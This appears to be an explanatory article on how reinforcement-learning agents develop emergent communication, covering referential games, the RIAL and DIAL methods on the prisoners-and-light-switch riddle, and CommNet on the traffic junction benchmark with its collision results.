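# How reinforcement-learning agents learn to communicate in cooperative tasks such as crossing a traffic junction

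## Why study communication in tasks rather than guessing games

Emergent communication is communication in a code that nobody designed. Software agents receive a channel for sending each other symbols or numbers, and at first these messages mean nothing. The agents then practice a task many thousands of times through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward instead of examples of the right answer. Some ways of using the channel earn more reward than others, so over time the agents settle on a protocol, sending certain messages in certain situations and responding to them in certain ways.

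One standard test is the traffic junction, a grid of cells where simulated cars that can barely see each other have to cross without colliding. But a simpler task, a guessing game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, is still by far the most common, according to Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*. Researchers have learned a good deal from that game about how codes arise, and its weaknesses are the best argument for also studying the traffic junction.

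### The referential game

Lewis studied coordination problems, where people do well only if their choices fit together. In his signaling game, one player knows something and sends a signal, and the other acts on it. Computer scientists call the usual modern version a referential game, in which a sender describes a target and a receiver must pick it out from several candidates.

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni trained two neural networks to play the game with photographs. The sender saw two pictures, drawn from 463 everyday concepts such as cat, apple and car. It knew which picture was the target and chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver saw the symbol and the same two pictures, shuffled, and picked one. Both agents earned 1 if it picked the target and 0 otherwise. The networks shared no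 weights and received no other instruction. After 50,000 rounds of training, they succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time in every configuration.

It was harder to establish what the symbols meant. One sender design used only two symbols even when it had 100 available, and those two roughly separated living from non-living things. Another design, built to compare the two pictures feature by feature, used up to 58. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol they most often triggered and checked how well the groups matched 20 human categories such as mammal or weapon. In the best case, 46 percent of objects belonged to their group's majority category, 27 percentage points above chance. To push the agents toward general concepts, the researchers then showed the sender and receiver different photographs of the same kind of thing, such as a Chihuahua and a Boston terrier. The agents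 still succeeded at least 92 percent of the time.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions and also tested agents trained on photographs with pairs of random noise vectors. Noise contains no dogs or cars, so an agent whose symbols stood for such concepts should have had no useful symbol to send. The table gives average success in percent; guessing would score 50.

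| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs for both agents | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs of the same concepts | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The agents did nearly as well on noise as on pictures. The sender's and receiver's internal representations correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.98 in the same-photograph game) but only weakly with the visual features they had started from (0.33). Two similar-looking photographs of avocados ended up far apart in the sender's representation, while a cabin in a field and a telephone ended up close together. From these results, Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the symbols marked some low-level difference between the two inputs. The figures in the table come from the best training run, and only 19 of 100 runs of the version with different photographs reached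 reliable communication.

This need not contradict the earlier finding about categories. Photographs of mammals tend to share colors and textures, so a code about shallow visual properties could partly match human categories. But near-perfect success in the game is weak evidence about what the symbols mean, because agents have no reason to develop a better code than the task requires. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of the field, notes that a strategy as crude as comparing average brightness in patches of the two pictures might need only two symbols.

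The game's second limit is that the receiver can beat chance only by using the symbol. A receiver that ignores it wins half the time, so any score well above half shows that a code exists. This makes results easy to interpret, but the game cannot show whether agents would communicate if they also had other things to do.

### When agents also act

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) distinguishes communication-focused games, where communicating is the whole task, from communication-assisted ones, where agents also move, negotiate or steer and messages only help them do so. The traffic junction belongs to the second group. It is a cooperative task because the cars share a reward, which they earn by driving.

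Agents that can act as well as send messages can coordinate through their actions instead. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which agents moved about a simulated world. When the researchers removed the verbal channel, the agents coordinated by pointing, guiding and pushing. In other experiments, agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what their messages contained. Cars at a junction could likewise coordinate by always giving way to one road. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the cars communicate, and researchers have had to develop separate tests for communication.

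The timing of messages also matters in tasks. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) takes up an older distinction between unsituated simulations, in which an agent can only communicate or only act, and situated ones, in which it can do both. The paper sharpens this distinction with an experiment in which a speaker who could see a whole maze guided a listener who saw at most the three cells ahead. When messages carried no penalty, the speaker sent one at every step. In the situated version, the listener had to stand still for a step to ask for advice, so each question delayed it.

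Listeners with a partial view and no memory learned to ask about 2.06 times per maze, close to the optimum of 2, once at each junction. Penalizing the speaker a fixed amount per message worked much worse, because speakers fell nearly silent early in training and few pairs found a working code. Raising the penalty gradually avoided that problem, but the agents kept talking almost as much as before. Even listeners with memory, which could have asked at any point in the maze, kept asking at the junctions, where they could use the answer at once. Cars that drive and signal in the same step are situated in the older sense, but if signaling takes no extra time, they lack the time pressure that led these listeners to ask so few questions.

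A junction also holds more than two agents, and they may all send messages at once. Each receiver then needs a way to combine them, such as averaging the messages or weighting some senders more heavily. Because the whole team receives a single reward, the penalty for a crash does not show whose message or driving was at fault.

### Who wants emergent communication, and for what

The oldest motive is the scientific one of finding out how language could have begun. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 publications, describes a field that started from this question and later shifted toward codes that are useful to machines. Bailey and colleagues argue that agents without prior training are still worth studying even now that large language models exist, because a model already trained on vast amounts of human text cannot reveal why a neural network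 would start combining symbols. Small models are enough for such work, since most of the interesting recent results they reviewed came from models with fewer than six million parameters, which run on an ordinary desktop computer.

Engineers who work on multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly want better machine teams, so they consider a code good if it raises the team's reward, even if it doesn't resemble a language. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of literature up to August 2024, starts from robots and autonomous vehicles that each see only part of their surroundings and can learn about the rest by communicating. The traffic junction task grew out of this concern.

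The most ambitious motive is to build machines that can work with people. Lazaridou and colleagues said their ultimate goal was conversational machines, and the pilot study *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) had already warned that agents could succeed in the game with a code that didn't match human meanings. Brandizzi organizes his review around human-machine interaction, and Peters and colleagues treat it as the long-run aim. There is some early evidence that people can understand agents trained this way. Lazaridou and colleagues alternated the guessing game with lessons in the ordinary names of 100 kinds of object. People who saw only the sender's word then picked the right one of two pictures 68 percent of the time, even though few of the pictures contained any of those objects. For example, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people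 who saw that pair guessed correctly.

The second and third motives can conflict. According to Chen and colleagues, training a fixed team for reward alone tends to produce messages that outsiders cannot read and that fail with new partners or in new tasks. Lazaridou and Baroni object that researchers nearly always test agents with the partners they trained with, so a good result may show only that the agents have adapted to each other. Such tests leave out unfamiliar partners, such as a person driving into a junction full of trained cars.

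### Two cars as a formal problem

Researchers usually describe tasks of this kind as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, with a communication channel added. An example with two cars is enough to explain the term.

Car A drives east and car B drives north, and their roads cross. The state is everything true of the situation at one moment, here the positions of both cars. Each car's observation is only its own position, which makes the problem "partially observable". Each car chooses an environment action, gas or brake. The current state and the two actions determine the next state, possibly with some chance involved, and a single reward that both cars share. The problem is "Markov" because no earlier states or actions are needed to predict what happens next. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the episode, with later rewards usually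 counting a little less.

The channel adds two steps before each action. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, car i first computes a message from its observation oᵢ and its memory hᵢ:

mᵢ = fᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ)

It then combines the messages it receives into a summary, cᵢ = gᵢ(messages from the others), and draws its action from its policy, the rule that turns what it has seen and heard into behavior:

aᵢ ~ πᵢ(oᵢ, cᵢ)

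In practice, f, g and π are usually parts of a neural network, though g can be a simple average. A message affects the world only through the cars that receive it.

An invented example shows how much a message can improve the team's reward. Suppose that two cars, A and B, are each at the edge of the crossing with probability one half, independently of each other, and are otherwise too far back to matter. The team's reward is −10 for a collision and −1 for each car that brakes at the edge. If both cars always go, they collide a quarter of the time, for an average reward of −2.5. If A always goes and B always brakes at the edge, the average is −0.5. Now suppose A sends a 1 when it is at the edge and a 0 when it is not, and B, when at the edge, brakes only if it receives a 1. The average rises to −0.25. No policy can do better, because at least one car has to brake whenever both are at the edge.

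Most of the improvement, from −2.5 to −0.5, came from a habit that required no messages, and the message added only the last 0.25. A code with 0 and 1 swapped would work just as well, so the cars also face the kind of coordination problem that interested Lewis. The example assumes a perfect channel, as most published methods do. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists instantaneous, reliable and unlimited messages as the usual assumptions, which real deployments rarely meet.

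### How the agents learn a code

Policy gradient methods adjust the weights of a policy network directly, in whatever direction raises the expected reward. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 and which Lazaridou and colleagues used for their guessing game. The agent draws an action at random according to its current probabilities, observes the reward, and changes its weights in proportion to

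reward × gradient of log π(action taken)

The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely, so a positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative reward makes it less likely. Suppose both cars are at the edge, A has sent a 1 and is going, and B is equally likely to brake or go. B receives a reward of −1 for braking and −10 for going. The rule pushes against both choices, but ten times as hard against going, so on average B becomes more likely to brake after a 1. The same rule can train the sender if its choice of symbol is treated as another action.

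Communication is hard to learn here because both cars have to learn at once. While A's symbols are still random, B can't learn anything from them and does best by always braking at the edge. But if B always brakes, A's symbols don't affect the reward, so A has no incentive to use them consistently. The pair can stay stuck at −0.5. Lazaridou and Baroni call the general form of this the joint exploration problem, in which each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Game theorists have long known that when sending a message doesn't directly affect the reward, a game can settle into a state where no language emerges.

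Parameter sharing, one of several techniques that make the problem easier, uses one set of network weights for all agents, so there is only one model to train and it learns from every car's experience. The drawback is that identical inputs produce identical behavior. In the two-car example, cars that share a policy, send no messages and cannot tell which road they are on can do no better than −0.9, which they reach when each goes one time in five. To behave differently, the cars need inputs that distinguish them, such as their routes or messages.

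Chen and colleagues describe centralized training with decentralized execution as the dominant framework for learned communication. During training, the learning algorithm may use information from all agents at once, such as their observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives, so the messages have to replace the shared information as far as they can. This framework suits simulated traffic well because the simulator tracks the position of every car, which a single car can't observe.

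The form of the messages also affects how agents learn. A continuous message is a vector of real numbers. Backpropagation can carry the receiver's error through this vector to the sender, showing how each number should have differed. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that this effectively turns the separate agents into one large network during training. A discrete message is a symbol from a finite set. Backpropagation cannot pass through a choice between symbols, so the sender has to learn from the reward alone, as in REINFORCE, or train with a continuous approximation of the symbols. Discrete codes are harder to learn, but closer to human language and to what digital radio links can carry.

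## A prison riddle and two ways to learn a signal

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of training senders, from reward alone and from the receiver's error, on the same tasks. One task is a riddle about prisoners and a light switch. It is much simpler than a traffic junction, and the researchers could write down the entire code the agents learned.

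### A light switch as a channel

In the original riddle, a warden locks 100 prisoners in separate cells. Each day he picks one at random, possibly someone he has picked before, and takes them to a room containing only a light and its switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on, may flip the switch, and may announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. The warden frees everyone if the announcement is true and executes everyone if it is false. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but afterwards they can communicate only through the light.

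*Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, an earlier paper by Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), describes a well-known solution in which the prisoners appoint one of themselves as the counter. Only the counter turns the light off, and every other prisoner turns it on exactly once. When the counter has turned it off 99 times, everyone must have visited. The plan never fails, but with 100 prisoners it takes about 28 years on average.

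The simulated prisoners had no plan and less time than the prisoners in the riddle. A game lasted at most 6 days with three prisoners and 10 days with four. A correct announcement earned the team 1, a false one −1, and no announcement 0. The switch is a one-bit channel because it has two positions and affects only what the next visitor sees.

As with the two cars, a fixed rule that needs no messages earns much of the reward. In 74 percent of games, all three prisoners have visited the room by day 6. If whoever is in the room on day 6 always makes the announcement, the average reward is 0.48. Prisoners who always knew how many had visited would average 0.74, so a code can add at most 0.26.

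### Why random exploration rarely finds a code

The prisoners face the same joint exploration problem as the two cars, but trusting a meaningless signal is worse for them. If a visitor announces because of the light while the others are still flipping the switch at random, the announcement will often be false, and the visitor will learn to ignore the light.

Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, put the problem into two short formulas. Let z be what only the sender knows, and U(a | z) the reward when the listener takes action a. After hearing message m, the listener can expect this reward from action a:

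Σ P(z | m) · U(a | z), summed over all z

If the sender picks messages at random, P(z | m) is just P(z). The message drops out of the formula, and the listener gains nothing by paying attention. The sender's expected reward from message m is

Σ π(a | m) · U(a | z), summed over all a

where π(a | m) is the probability that the listener responds to m with a. If the listener acts at random, this is the same for every message, so the sender gains nothing by choosing carefully.

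Optimizing both agents together does not always solve the problem. Cope and McBurney also consider a sender who can either signal or take a fixed reward for doing something else. If that reward is 0.5 and the listener earns 1 for guessing which of four things the sender saw, the pair averages 0.75 without signals, which is the 0.5 plus a one-in-four chance of guessing right. With a perfect code, the pair would earn 1, but a code is better than not signaling only if the listener guesses right more than 75 percent of the time. An optimizer that always keeps the better of two strategies will therefore discard a half-formed code that lets the listener guess right 60 percent of the time, since it earns the pair only 0.6.

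The prisoners also have an enormous number of policies to search. On any day, a prisoner is in a cell, in the room with the light on, or in the room with the light off, which makes 3ᵗ possible histories after t days. For each history, a policy specifies whether to announce and how to leave the switch, which gives four possible combinations. Over 10 days, this comes to 4^88,572 policies for one prisoner. Foerster's doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the total for a team of four as 4^354,288, a number with more than 213,000 digits. This count is somewhat too high because a prisoner in a cell has nothing to choose, but leaving out those cases would cut the exponent by only a third.

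### RIAL: the message as an action

Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats sending a message like any other action. It uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates each possible action's Q-value, the total reward to expect after taking that action.

Each day, a prisoner's network takes in what the prisoner observes, including the light if the prisoner is in the room, along with the prisoner's previous choices and a memory of earlier days. It outputs one set of Q-values for the actions and another for the messages. The agent picks the action and the message with the highest values, except that 5 percent of the time it chooses at random in order to explore. Training then moves the Q-value of each choice toward

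reward received + highest Q-value on the next day

The sender's network gets no feedback from the next visitor's network, so the sender has to learn from the team's reward, which may come days later, whether leaving the light on helped.

Deep Q-learning normally also retrains on stored games. Foerster and colleagues switched this off because a stored game records how the other prisoners used to behave, and a signal's meaning may have changed since then.

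### DIAL: the receiver's error flows back

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) keeps Q-learning for the actions but trains the messages by backpropagation. During training, the sender's network outputs a real number m instead of choosing a switch position. The method adds random noise to m and maps the result to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. The receiver's network uses this number to estimate its own Q-values, and backpropagation carries the error in those estimates back through the message to the sender's weights. After training, the system reduces the message to a single bit, which is 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

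The noise, which had a standard deviation of 2 in most of the experiments, prepares the sender for this rounding. An output of 0 can easily arrive as anything from 0.12 to 0.88, so the receiver learns very little from it. An output of 10 arrives as more than 0.99 in over 99 percent of cases. The sender can therefore get a clear message through only by pushing its outputs far above or far below zero, where rounding barely changes them. In experiments without the noise, the outputs stayed bunched around the middle.

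Without enough noise, a real number can also carry more than one bit during training, and rounding then removes the extra information. Foerster and colleagues showed this with a game in which two agents told each other which handwritten digit they saw. Identifying one of ten digits requires four bits. With weak noise and only one message, rounding cut the agents' reward to about 70 percent of its training level, but with four messages it did not reduce the reward.

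A thought experiment in Foerster's thesis explains why the sender learns more from the receiver's error than from the reward. The sender sees one coin, with sides 0 and 1, and the receiver sees another. After getting the sender's message, the receiver picks 0 or 1, and the team earns +1 if the two coins and the pick add up to an even number and −1 if they don't. Before there is a code, either message is followed by +1 half the time and −1 half the time. In RIAL these outcomes cancel out, so on average the sender has nothing to learn from. In DIAL the correction passed back to the sender also depends on the receiver's coin and pick. It gives the direction in which the message should have moved in that case, and these corrections do not cancel.

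### Results for three and four prisoners

Foerster and colleagues ran each method with and without parameter sharing. Prisoners with shared weights also received an index number, so they could still behave differently.

| Method | Three prisoners | Four prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL, shared weights | Optimal, faster than RIAL | Best result |
| DIAL, separate weights | Optimal | About the same as RIAL with shared weights |
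| RIAL, shared weights | Optimal | Worse than DIAL with shared weights |
| RIAL, separate weights | Optimal | No better than agents without a channel |

With three prisoners, every method solved the riddle within 5,000 training episodes and did far better than agents without a channel. The methods' results differed only with four prisoners. RIAL with separate weights failed, as expected from the joint exploration problem, since each prisoner had to find the same convention alone. Sharing weights and passing gradients each helped, and combining them worked best.

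The gap was wider in the digit games. When the agents had to send a digit one bit at a time over several steps, DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn at all.

### The code that three prisoners learned

To find out what the switch had come to mean, Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 games played by agents trained with DIAL and summarized their behavior as a decision tree. From day 3 onward, "off" means that one prisoner has visited so far and "on" means that two have. No signal for three is necessary, because the third prisoner to arrive ends the game. The rules are:

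- On day 1, the switch position doesn't matter. The next visitor knows that exactly one visit has taken place.
- On day 2, a prisoner who has been in the room before turns the light off, since nobody else has visited. A new prisoner leaves it on.
- From day 3, a prisoner who has been before changes nothing. A new prisoner who finds the light off turns it on, and a new prisoner who finds it on makes the announcement.

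Suppose the warden calls prisoners A, A, B, A and C. On day 2, A recognizes the room and turns the light off. On day 3, B is new, finds the light off and turns it on. On day 4, A leaves the light on. On day 5, C is new and finds the light on, which means two others have visited, so C correctly announces that all three have. The team never announces falsely or misses a chance to announce correctly.

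The light is only part of this code. Each prisoner also has to remember whether they have visited and which day it is, and must respond to the same switch position differently depending on that memory, so an observer who recorded only the light would have trouble working out what it meant.

In the earlier paper, which used a method similar to RIAL, Foerster and colleagues directly tested whether the switch mattered by disabling it for some teams. The two groups' scores diverged after about 3,500 episodes, and only teams with a working switch did better than the rule of announcing on the last day.

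With four prisoners, a new arrival may find that one, two or three others have visited, and the switch's two positions can't distinguish all three cases. In the earlier experiments, the agents typically used the switch to separate two visitors from three, and they made false announcements about 5 percent of the time. Most runs reached nearly 90 percent of the score possible with full knowledge, though some did no better than the last-day rule. NIPS (2016), the conference that published the DIAL paper, made its reviews public, and one reviewer objected that DIAL also fell short of the optimum with four prisoners. But that optimum was the score of a team that knew the true state, and one bit may not be enough to match it.

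### What later tests found

A receiver trained with DIAL learns from real numbers but has to act on bits after training. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) fixes this mismatch with a variant called ST-DRU. It sends bits during training too, but calculates the sender's corrections as if the messages were real numbers. Of the five methods the paper compares, only ST-DRU worked in every environment.

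However, passing gradients does not guarantee a better code. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) retested ST-DRU and RIAL in a harder setting, and this time RIAL did better. Its success rate was 69 percent, about 20 percentage points above that of silent agents. A sender with a hand-designed code beat RIAL by another 25 points and ST-DRU by 45. The channel could therefore carry a much better code than either method found, which suggests that the difficulty was in finding one.

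Researchers have also tried to make the search easier. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) added a training incentive for senders to let their messages depend on what they see. With this incentive, 84 percent of runs in a treasure hunt beat the best score achieved without communication. With a similar incentive for receivers to react to messages, 64 percent did. The paper concludes that these incentives do not completely solve the joint exploration problem.

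### The "one large network" objection

Backpropagating through a channel, as DIAL does, joins the agents into one large network. Lazaridou and Baroni argue that this gives each agent access to the other's internal states, which people never have when they talk to each other. In their view, discrete symbols like RIAL's are what make a simulation genuinely multi-agent. The NIPS reviewer similarly objected that people in teams do not share memories, but the authors' reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's rating slightly.

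DIAL's defenders can answer that the large network exists only during training. Afterwards, each prisoner runs a separate copy with its own memory, and only one bit passes between them. CommNet, another method from 2016, still uses continuous messages after training. This difference may be all that matters to engineers, since they can often train a group of robots together in a simulator. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), for example, uses DIAL to train agents that exchange one-bit messages while defending a simulated computer network.

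Foerster and colleagues also compare the gradient to the feedback listeners give by looking interested or confused. This argument is weaker, because a confused look shows a speaker that something went wrong, but a gradient specifies how the message should have been different.

The objection also applies to RIAL with shared weights, the version of RIAL that worked best, because agents with identical networks are hardly independent either. Of the four versions, only RIAL with separate weights trained the agents independently, and it failed with four prisoners. Later researchers, however, have trained cars without shared gradients.

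Joint training causes the most trouble when an agent meets a partner from outside its team. In an interview on the reinforcement-learning podcast TalkRL, Foerster illustrated this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay a dollar and one pays 90 cents. A team trained together can settle on any of the nine, but two strangers who cannot confer should both choose the 90-cent lever, because it is the only one that stands out. The positions of a light switch have no such obvious meaning, so a prisoner who has learned that "on" means two visitors would make false announcements in a team where "on" means one.

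## The traffic junction and the first cars that learned to signal

Cars at a traffic junction all move and signal at once, and their number changes as some arrive and others leave. The prisoners, by contrast, used their switch one at a time, and there were never more than four of them. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) proposed the junction as a test of communication under these more demanding conditions. It also introduced CommNet, the network that controlled the first cars to learn signals there. Researchers still use both, for example in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026), which studies communication over channels with limited capacity.

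### The rules of the junction

In the standard version, two two-way roads cross on a 14-by-14 grid. At each time step, a new car enters from each of the four directions with a fixed probability, which is 0.2 at full traffic, as long as fewer than ten cars are on the grid. The simulator assigns each car one of three routes at random and removes the car when it reaches its destination at the edge. A car can only choose gas, which moves it one cell along its route, or brake, which keeps it where it is.

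Each car knows its own identity number, location and route. It also sees these details for any car in the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. It can't see beyond that block, but it can send messages to every other car on the grid.

Two cars collide when they occupy the same cell. A collision costs the team 10 but has no other effect, so the cars simply drive on. To discourage traffic jams, every car also costs the team 0.01 times τ at each step, where τ is the number of steps since that car arrived. The reward at time t is therefore

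r(t) = −10 · C(t) − 0.01 · Σ τᵢ, summed over all cars i on the grid

where C(t) is the number of collisions at that moment. Every car receives this same total. The episode ends after 40 steps and counts as a failure if there was even one collision.

### What a delay costs

Because the time penalty grows with every step, a car that completes its trip in 14 steps costs the team

0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 14) = 1.05

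Waiting for five steps lengthens a trip from 14 steps to 19 and raises its total penalty from 1.05 to 1.90, an increase of 0.85. If the penalty for a collision is 10, the wait is worthwhile whenever it removes a collision risk of more than 8.5 percent. Braking for a single step adds only 0.15, so it is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5 percent. A car should therefore brake even if it only slightly suspects that another is coming, and a message can reduce the team's penalty by 0.15 each time it prevents a needless one-step stop.

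A stopped car may also hold up the cars behind it, which adds their delays to its own. Delaying a car that has already waited increases the team's penalty more. One more step adds 0.20 to the penalty for a car that is five steps late, compared with 0.15 for a car that has not been delayed. The team therefore does slightly better when the car that has been on the road longest goes first, but a car cannot see how long another has been driving.

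The success rate does not measure delays. A car that stood still for all 40 steps would add 8.20 to the team's penalty, less than a single collision would, and the episode would still count as a success if nothing ran into it. A high success rate therefore means the cars drive safely, but traffic may still move slowly.

### Easy and hard versions

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also built a smaller and a larger junction. Later papers usually call the standard version "medium".

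| | Easy | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7 by 7 | 14 by 14 | 18 by 18 |
| Layout | One junction, one-way roads | One junction, two-way roads | Four junctions, two-way roads |
| Entry points | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Routes from each entry | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Most cars at once | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Arrival probability per entry at full traffic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The hard version has more complicated routes but less traffic, with an average of 0.4 cars arriving per step compared with 0.8 in the standard version. That makes about 16 cars over 40 steps, so the limit of 20 rarely matters. The standard grid is usually full. If trips take 14 steps, about 11 cars would be on the road without the limit of ten.

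Other researchers have since changed the details of the task. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), for instance, episodes last 20, 40 or 60 steps depending on the difficulty, and each car receives a penalty for its own collisions and delays instead of sharing the team's total penalty.

### What cars can manage without messages

Suppose one car is just west of a crossing cell and another is just south of it. If both choose gas, they will collide. But the cars are diagonal neighbors, so each is inside the other's 3 by 3 view and can still brake in time.

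Two cars that see each other still do not know which should go first. If both brake, they lose a time step and face the same choice again. A fixed rule, such as letting the car from the west go first, solves this without any message, and the cars have the information to follow it because they know their locations.

A third car directly behind the southern one has a harder problem. It can see the car in front, but both choose their actions at the same moment, so it has to guess whether the car in front will brake. An earlier message about the approaching western car would let both prepare.

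### CommNet step by step

All cars in CommNet share the same weights. At each time step, an encoder first turns car j's observation into a hidden state hⱼ, a list of 50 numbers. The network then repeatedly applies two equations:

hⱼⁱ⁺¹ = fⁱ(hⱼⁱ, cⱼⁱ)

cⱼⁱ⁺¹ = 1/(J − 1) · Σ hₖⁱ⁺¹, summed over all cars k other than j

Here J is the number of cars, and the superscript i counts rounds of updating. In the first equation, a car computes a new hidden state from its old one and c, the summary of what it has received. In the second, its new summary is the average of the other cars' new hidden states. In the first round, c is zero because the cars have not yet communicated. After the last round, a decoder turns each hidden state into probabilities for gas and brake, and the car draws its action from them.

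In the simplest design, f is a single layer of a neural network:

hⱼⁱ⁺¹ = σ(H hⱼⁱ + C cⱼⁱ)

H and C are tables of learned weights, H for the car's own state and C for what it receives. σ is a simple nonlinear function.

To illustrate the averaging, suppose there are three cars and each car's state is a single number. Let H be 1 and C be −1, and let σ replace negative results with zero.

| Car | State | Average of the other two | New state |
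|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15 | 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 |
| Y | 0.3 | (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45 | 0.3 − 0.45, so 0 |
| Z | 0 | (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60 | 0 − 0.60, so 0 |

If the decoder has learned to choose gas for a high state and brake for zero, X goes and the other two wait. All three cars apply the same rule, but they act differently because they started from different states.

Averaging works for any number of cars in any order, so cars can join and leave. But the average doesn't show which car sent what, so if the sender's location matters, the message has to encode it. A signal also weakens as traffic grows. If one car sends 1 and the rest send 0, each of the others receives 0.5 when there are three cars but only 0.11 when there are ten. And if one car sends 1 while another sends −1, a third car receives the same zero as if both had been silent.

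Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried three kinds of module for f. The feedforward module has no memory and goes through two rounds of updating before each action. The other two are a plain recurrent network (RNN) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that keeps information better over many steps. In both recurrent modules, the hidden state carries over from one time step to the next and i counts time steps, so a message affects its receivers one step later.

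A NIPS reviewer of *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016) pointed out that no car can compute its next state until it has received signals from all the others, so the whole fleet has to exchange messages in step. This is easy in a simulator but would be difficult over real radio links.

### Training in rising traffic

The cars learned by a policy gradient method similar to REINFORCE, with one addition. The network also predicts how much reward the team will collect from the current state until the end of the episode. The learning rule then changes the weights in proportion to

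(actual remaining reward − predicted remaining reward) × gradient of log π(action taken)

The prediction matters at the junction because the rewards there are never positive. Without it, the rule would make nearly every action less likely, good or bad. If the prediction was −3 and the team got −2, the rule makes the action more likely.

As in DIAL, backpropagation can carry a correction from one car's choice of gas or brake through the averaged messages to the cars that sent them.

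Training followed a curriculum, in which the task became harder in stages. For the first 100 epochs, or training periods, the arrival probability was 0.05 at each entry, which is one new car every five steps on average across all entries. The probability then rose steadily to 0.2 over the next 100 epochs and stayed there for the last 100. With few cars on the road, a change in the team's reward usually has only one or two possible causes, so it is easier to learn from. Each epoch had 100 weight updates, with 288 episodes per update, so training took about 8.6 million episodes in all. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained every model five times from different random starting weights.

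### How often the cars collided

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* compares CommNet with three alternatives. In the independent model, cars could not communicate. The fully connected model was a single large network that received the encoded observations of all cars and chose all their actions. In the discrete model, cars sent symbols and learned from reward alone how to choose them. Each receiver could tell which symbols had been sent, but not which cars had sent them or how many times. A copy of the research code, JangoAI's *Communication Neural Network (CommNet)*, suggests a vocabulary of ten symbols for this model.

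The table gives the percentage of episodes in the standard version with at least one collision, followed by the standard deviation over the five training runs.

| Module | Independent | Fully connected | Discrete messages | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 2.2 ± 0.6 |
| RNN | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 1.4 |
| LSTM | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |

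CommNet did best with every kind of module. Independent LSTM cars, which had no communication channel, avoided all collisions in about 91 percent of episodes, and CommNet with LSTM modules failed about five sixths less often. As with the two cars in the earlier example, most of the success came from driving habits that needed no messages.

Discrete messages lowered the LSTM cars' failure rate by only one percentage point, which is well within the variation between runs. They helped much more on the easy version, where at most five cars share the road. The failure rate there was 15.8 percent for independent cars, 1.1 percent with discrete messages and 0.3 percent with CommNet.

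The fully connected model's results puzzled one of the NIPS reviewers. A network that receives every car's observations should do at least as well as cars that only exchange summaries, yet it did worse than CommNet throughout, and its RNN version had more collisions than cars that could not communicate. The reviewer suspected that it had too many weights to train well, and asked for a comparison with a similar model whose weights were shared. This is plausible because CommNet can apply what it learns from one car to all the others. Part of CommNet's advantage may therefore come from easier training rather than from communication. Another reviewer complained that every model in the comparison came from the same researchers, which made it hard to judge how difficult the task was.

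### The weak result on four junctions

With the RNN module, CommNet's failure rate on the hard version was 22.5 percent, against 26.9 percent for independent cars and 28.2 percent for cars with discrete messages. On the standard grid, CommNet with this module had cut failures by about 60 percent relative to independent cars, but here it cut them by only 16 percent. With five runs of each model and standard deviations of around 6 percentage points, the difference on the hard version could easily be due to chance.

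One possible reason is that a car on the larger grid averages in messages from cars at other junctions, which are irrelevant to its next move. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore tried a version in which cars received messages only from nearby cars, within a range of 5 in JangoAI's sample command. It failed 21.1 percent of the time, hardly better than before. So messages from distant cars were at most part of the problem, though later methods that let a car weight some messages more heavily did improve on plain averaging.

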